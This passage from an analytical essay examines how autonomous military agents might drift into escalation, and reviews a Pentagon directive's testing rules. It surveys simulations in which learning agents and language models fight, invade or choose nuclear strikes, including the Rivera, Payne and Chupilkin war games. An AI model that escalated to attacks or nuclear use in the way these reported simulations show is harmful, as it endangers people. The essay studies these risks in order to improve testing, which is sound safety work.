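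The directive's tests are also meant mainly to catch unintended engagements, in which force hits something commanders did not mean to target. In an escalatory equilibrium, every attack could hit an approved target. The directive does require developers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to test against adaptive adversaries. Testers could interpret both requirements to cover a slow drift towards hostility, but neither mentions a pattern that two sides create together.

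Experts disagree about where the revision will lead. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 policy, told Breaking Defense that updating it made sense as the technology changed. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing, and he asked in a June letter to the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if that happened (Gallego, 2026).

### Which tests a developer could run

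The tests that researchers used on pricing programs would also reveal something about military agents, but a military developer has only its own agent to test. The table separates what the developer could learn alone from what would require the adversary's actual policy.

| Test | What the developer could learn alone | What requires the adversary's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Force a simulated rival to push in, or to back off, for one encounter | How its own agent responds | Whether the real pair would return to calm |
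| Pair the agent with unfamiliar opponents | Whether its restraint depends on its training partner | How it would behave with the real rival |
| Search for the best reply to the agent | How a rival could exploit it | Whether the real rival would do so |
| Search for the agent's best plan against the rival | Only its best plan against a stand-in | Whether the two policies form an equilibrium |

Forced shocks are the simplest of these tests, and developers should include both intrusions and withdrawals. Testing only intrusions would miss a drone that, like most of the audited pricing programs, also retaliates when its rival backs off. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe another case worth testing, in which a border patrol system mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

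For the second test, several teams on the same side could train agents separately and then pair them with each other. If the agents hold back only with the partners they trained with, their restraint depends on a convention that the enemy does not share. If they also hold back with unfamiliar partners, their restraint probably comes from the payoffs in the simulator, which is more reassuring, but only if those payoffs are accurate.

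The best-response search is harder than for the pricing programs, which had only 225 situations. With a billion positions, a developer would have to train an opponent to look for weaknesses, and some might still exist even if it found none. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that small changes in input can cause chaotic changes in the behaviour of machine-learning systems, which makes comprehensive testing very difficult.

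If an agent keeps learning, each of these tests describes only the version tested. A developer could test the learning rule itself by running many copies against many learning opponents and recording how often they end in calm, in hostility or with one side always giving way. Calvano and colleagues did much the same when they ran 1,000 sessions with the same settings.

The adversary's policy is harder to obtain. Recordings of past encounters show only how the adversary behaved in situations that occurred, which may not include any intrusion. A stolen copy would be more complete, but it would be out of date after the adversary's next update. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. One state could then tell another that an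 intrusion had come from a faulty update and not from an order, without handing over its policy.

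## Experiments with agents in simulated conflict

Researchers have studied opposing agents in grid worlds, in a board game and in imaginary crises between nuclear powers. Whether the agents learn while they play affects what these experiments show about unplanned restraint or escalation.

A reinforcement learner forms its habits while it plays. If it ends up attacking its rival in every encounter, it might have learned a different habit against a different rival. A language model gets its habits from training on text, and its parameters stay fixed during the game. It can respond to earlier moves that appear in its prompt, but it begins the next game unchanged. If language models go to war in 65 per cent of games, that figure measures how they react to a particular prompt rather than behaviour that two opponents learned by playing each other.

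### Apples and beams

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment with learning agents. In its game Gathering, two agents move around a small map and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Each apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward directly. Each agent trained its own neural network by Q-learning over 40 million steps.

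The agents used the beam more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often an agent fired, the agent almost always fired more.

A rough calculation shows why scarcity has this effect. Suppose one agent can pick up at most c apples per step and the map grows s apples per step. If s is at least 2c, both agents can collect at full speed, so shooting only wastes time. If s is below c, each agent collects s/2 while both are present, and an agent on its own collects s. An agent that shoots for k steps gives up at most ks/2 apples, and it gains Ns/2 if its rival is then away for N steps. Shooting therefore increases the agent's total whenever N is larger than k, at least against a rival that doesn't shoot back.

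The agents were not rewarded for aggression, so a designer who looked only at the reward might not have expected it. It is still a fairly ordinary failure to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues matched policies from peaceful and aggressive training environments against each other and found that the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual attack is unsurprising. Unlike the pricing programs, the agents had no memory of their rival's earlier moves and chose each move from their current view of the map. Calvano and colleagues' programs lost most of their extra profit when run without memory.

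In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn a reward if both are close by when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the shared reward was larger or when they could share it from further apart. Wolfpack's payoffs also form a prisoner's dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues found that a factor that encourages cooperation in one of the two games discourages it in the other. A payoff table like the one for the patrol drones can therefore leave out what decides whether learners cooperate, such as how hard each strategy is to learn and carry out.

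Researchers still use Gathering, which is one of two test games in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026). In that paper, a language model produces the agents' policies and trial and error plays a smaller part.

### Territory and invasion

In an undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), four agents take turns moving on a board of 16 squares. An agent claims the squares it passes through and earns 1 per turn for each square it owns. Moving onto another agent's square earns 10 and costs the owner 25. If each agent owns four squares, it earns 4 per turn when all agents stay on their own squares and 14 when it alone invades. If every agent invades once and is invaded once per round, each gets 4 + 10 − 25 = −11.

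Ordinary Q-learners hardly did better in this "Civilization Game" than agents that moved at random. They kept invading one another, and any improvement was temporary. The invasions may reflect how little the agents had learned rather than lasting escalation. Long counts about 67 million states in the game, and his main comparison ran for 250,000 moves, so no agent could have visited even half a per cent of the states.

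Long then added three mechanisms inspired by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Each agent also updated its estimates from the other agents' moves. After each round, the agents voted whether to defer to a "Sovereign", and if a majority agreed, all four had to stay put until the next vote. Agents received a bonus when a vote succeeded. Invasions fell to zero over three runs.

The rules produce part of this result directly, since nobody can invade after a successful vote. Because Long tested the three mechanisms only together, the separate effect of sharing experience is unknown. Opposing armed forces could not use this combination, because they would not share their software's updates and no majority could bind the side that lost the vote.

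### Two agents on crossing paths

The experiment closest to the case of the two patrol drones comes from *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025). Two neural-network Q-learners start at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each has to reach the opposite edge. An agent receives a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for each step. The agents start face to face in one version, and their paths cross at right angles in the other.

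Both agents face the same situation, but after training one went straight to its target while the other stepped aside or waited. Chance decided the roles, because the agent that first found the reward learned to go straight and the other learned to work around that agent. Reddi and Vinnicombe show that the payoffs are those of hawks and doves, another name for chicken, so this one-sided yielding is what we expected. They do not report how many times they repeated the training, so it is hard to judge how reliably one agent learns to yield.

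As long as the pair stays together, the result is efficient because only one agent makes a detour, but agents from different pairs can collide. Suppose two navies each train such a pair in their own simulator and install one agent at random. Half the time, one installed agent goes straight and the other gives way. In a quarter of cases both give way and lose a little time, and in the remaining quarter both go straight and collide. A navy would probably not choose at random, however. If each installs its higher-scoring agent, both install the one that goes straight, and the two collide every time.

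Reddi and Vinnicombe did not pair their agents with new partners, so this is a prediction. An agent that usually goes straight might still swerve when a newcomer moves in an unfamiliar way, but because its original partner usually gave way, it had little reason to learn how.

### Diplomacy without messages

Researchers have tested something like this mismatch in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century and reveal their orders at the same time. A player can rarely advance without another's support. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

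Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained agents through self-play, meaning against copies of themselves. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, self-play alone produced an agent that beat strong human players. That variant is zero-sum, so the agent did not need to share conventions with its opponent.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent from scratch for the full seven-player game. It played competently against agents of its own kind, but its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on records of human games. They took this as a sign that the full game has several equilibria, and concluded that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman performance.

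In 2022, much of the same team kept the self-play but penalised agents for straying too far from human moves. Two of the resulting agents entered a tournament with 62 people, and both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. This remedy requires many records of how the other side plays, which developers of military agents lack.

### Eight nations run by one model

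Language models let researchers run a new kind of experiment, because a model can play a head of state without being trained on the game. An influential early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences after each day. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

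None of the five models de-escalated significantly over the 14 days in any of the three situations. The average escalation score was higher at the end than at the start in every case, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 even when the game began without an incident. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have chosen to disarm.

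Rivera and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 under the same rules and with the same eight nations. The released version never launched a nuclear attack. The base version had not gone through the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks. It also worked from a shorter record of past events, which may have contributed to the gap, but much of the gap probably comes from training that took place before the game began.

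These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues presented their results as a proof of concept.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which, in each game, two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. On each turn, both players declare an intention and then choose one of 30 actions, which range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action need not match the declared intention. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

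At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne counted 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued, allowing the opponent to reply. The opponent de-escalated after only 4 of them, or 14 per cent, though the main text gives 18 per cent for the same threshold. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions.

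The rules of the game explain much of this. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A leader who answers a nuclear strike with something milder therefore loses ground. Payne describes the contest as zero-sum, so the two sides had nothing to gain from mutual restraint. The scenario descriptions also encourage escalation, because each one warns of dire consequences for backing down or losing. So the 4 in 28 figure reflects how these models behave when escalation is rewarded, and is poor evidence on whether a nuclear strike would make a real government back down.

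Restraint lasted in one game, in which two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of a crisis over alliances and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In a different scenario, a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. One game of each pairing is very little evidence.

The calm between the two GPT-5.2 copies was also not an equilibrium in the sense used here, because a more aggressive player could have done better against either of them. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models. The two copies held back because they had the same habit, and neither could punish a partner that stopped holding back.

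That habit changed when the scenario set a deadline. GPT-5.2's typical peak on Payne's scale of escalation, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of its eight games against other models. It reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because of a rule that sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps to imitate accidents. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, because the scenarios with deadlines also included a threatened first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

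### War in the first round

The largest and simplest of these experiments is in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). In each period, each agent either attacks or does nothing, and a single attack ends the game. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for an agent is to attack alone, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game could last up to ten periods, but in the baseline the agents were told only that the number was unknown.

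Chupilkin changed one thing at a time: he added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send each other public messages. Copies of a single model played every role in a game. He ran 20 games for each of four models in each condition, 320 in all. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

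| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The choice of model matters at least as much as the conditions do. In the baseline, under identical rules, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Claude Sonnet in none.

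The timing of the wars confirms that they did not result from learning. Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act. When the first period was peaceful, peace nearly always lasted to the end.

If each agent makes its opening move independently, with a fixed chance of attacking that depends only on the model, we can estimate that chance from Chupilkin's results. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini avoid war in 25 per cent of games, so each copy must hold back with probability 0.5. The same calculation for the other models predicts about 26 baseline wars in which both sides attack and 26 in which only one does. Chupilkin observed 27 and 25. The agents behaved as if they chose independently, with no sign of the joint conventions that co-trained pairs develop.

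This also helps to explain why a third agent makes war more likely. A third independent agent adds one more chance that somebody attacks, which alone would raise the war rate from 65 to about 71 per cent. The observed rate of 81.3 per cent is higher mainly because of Claude Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games. Adding firms also makes collusion harder in the pricing experiments, but the pricing programs have to learn to coordinate, while the agents in these games only have to avoid attacking at the start.

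Letting agents exchange messages reduced the war rate to 42.5 per cent. Agents used the messages to promise restraint or propose rules, such as announcing any attack a round in advance. Of the 34 wars, 27 were one-sided attacks. This result is useful for designing hotlines between automated systems, but it isn't evidence of tacit coordination, because the agents communicated openly.

### What a known last round proves

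All 80 games with a known end finished in war, 60 of them in the first period. This seems to confirm the theory of repeated games, in which a known last encounter removes restraint from every earlier one. Chupilkin classified 27.3 per cent of the models' written reasoning entries as using this argument, called backward induction, compared with 1.2 per cent in the baseline.

His game, however, differs from the textbook one in that an attack ends it, so nobody can retaliate, and the attacker gives up whatever the remaining periods would have brought. Suppose the payoffs are those of the patrol drones and add up from period to period. In the tenth period, both agents attack and get 1 each. In the ninth, an agent facing a peaceful rival gets 5 by attacking at once, or 3 + 1 = 4 by holding back and then fighting in the tenth. Both agents therefore attack in the ninth period, and the same comparison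 applies in every earlier period.

If the payoff for a lone attack falls from 5 to 3.5, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but holding back in the ninth period now earns 4 against 3.5 for attacking. Nine peaceful periods followed by an attack in the tenth become an equilibrium. Immediate war also remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back.

Chupilkin gave the models only the ranking of the payoffs, and the prompt does not specify whether payoffs add up over time. If only the final outcome counts, the argument for immediate attack holds whatever the payoff values are. If payoffs add up, the argument depends on values that the models never received. GPT-5 nevertheless concluded that attacking was better in every period. The models may have reproduced a familiar argument about a similar game without checking whether it applied to this one.

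In the baseline, the agents depart further from what patience would recommend. With an unknown end, a discount factor of 0.9 and the drones' payoffs, lasting peace is worth 30. An agent that expects its rival to hold back with probability p, and peace to last if it does, gets 30p by holding back and 5p + (1 − p) by attacking. Holding back is better when p is above 1/26, or about 4 per cent, so striking first makes sense only if the agent is nearly certain that its rival will attack. In one baseline game, GPT-5 instead reasoned that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which ignores how likely that payoff is.

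In Payne's games without a deadline, the models still knew that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest, so strict backward induction would have applied there too. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in those games and escalated only when the scenario set a nearer deadline. A language model's response to a known end seems to depend on how prominent the end is in the prompt, a factor that backward induction leaves out.

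A Q-learner cannot reason backwards from the last period, but if it observes the period number, it can learn that attacking earns a higher reward in the last period, then in the one before, and so on. Peace would then erode gradually from the end. A Q-learner that does not observe the period number cannot anticipate the last period. Opposing forces seldom know which encounter will be their last, but the expiry of a treaty or an announced withdrawal could give them a known end date, and a designer can decide whether the software observes that date.

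### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies has two independently built systems learning against each other with realistic military rewards. The table shows how close each one comes to that setup.

| Experiment | Do the agents learn by playing? | Who built the two sides? | What do the agents pursue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | Yes | One team, same algorithm | Apples |
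| Long, Civilization Game | Yes, though not much without extra mechanisms | One author, same algorithm | Territory and invasion bonuses |
| Reddi and Vinnicombe, crossing paths | Yes | One team, same algorithm | Arriving quickly without a collision |
| Bakhtin and colleagues, Diplomacy | Yes, but not when they meet agents built on human games | One team, two training methods | Winning the board game |
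| Rivera and colleagues, eight nations | No | Copies of one model | National goals given in the prompt |
| Payne, nuclear crises | No | Different companies in 18 of 21 games | Territory, which goes to the side that escalates more |
| Chupilkin, attack or do nothing | No | Copies of one model | A ranking of four outcomes |

Only Payne's tournament regularly paired separately built systems, and those systems do not learn. The learning agents trained with partners that used the same method. Because of coupling, results from such pairs may overstate how easily two armed forces' systems would coordinate. The agents in Gathering and the Civilization Game kept fighting even though they shared a method, and it is hard to guess whether less similar agents would fight more or just take longer to settle.

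Much of the missing experiment would take few resources. Two teams could each write learning software for something like the crossing-paths game, keep it secret from each other, and have the two systems learn against one another several hundred times. They could then count how often the pairs settle into mutual restraint, mutual attack or one side always giving way, and match the agents with new opponents to see which patterns persist.

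Setting the rewards would be the hard part. Each team would need to decide how many kilometres of coast a lost drone is worth, and how much worse it is to start a war than to lose a patrol route. Armed forces publish very little about how they would set those numbers.
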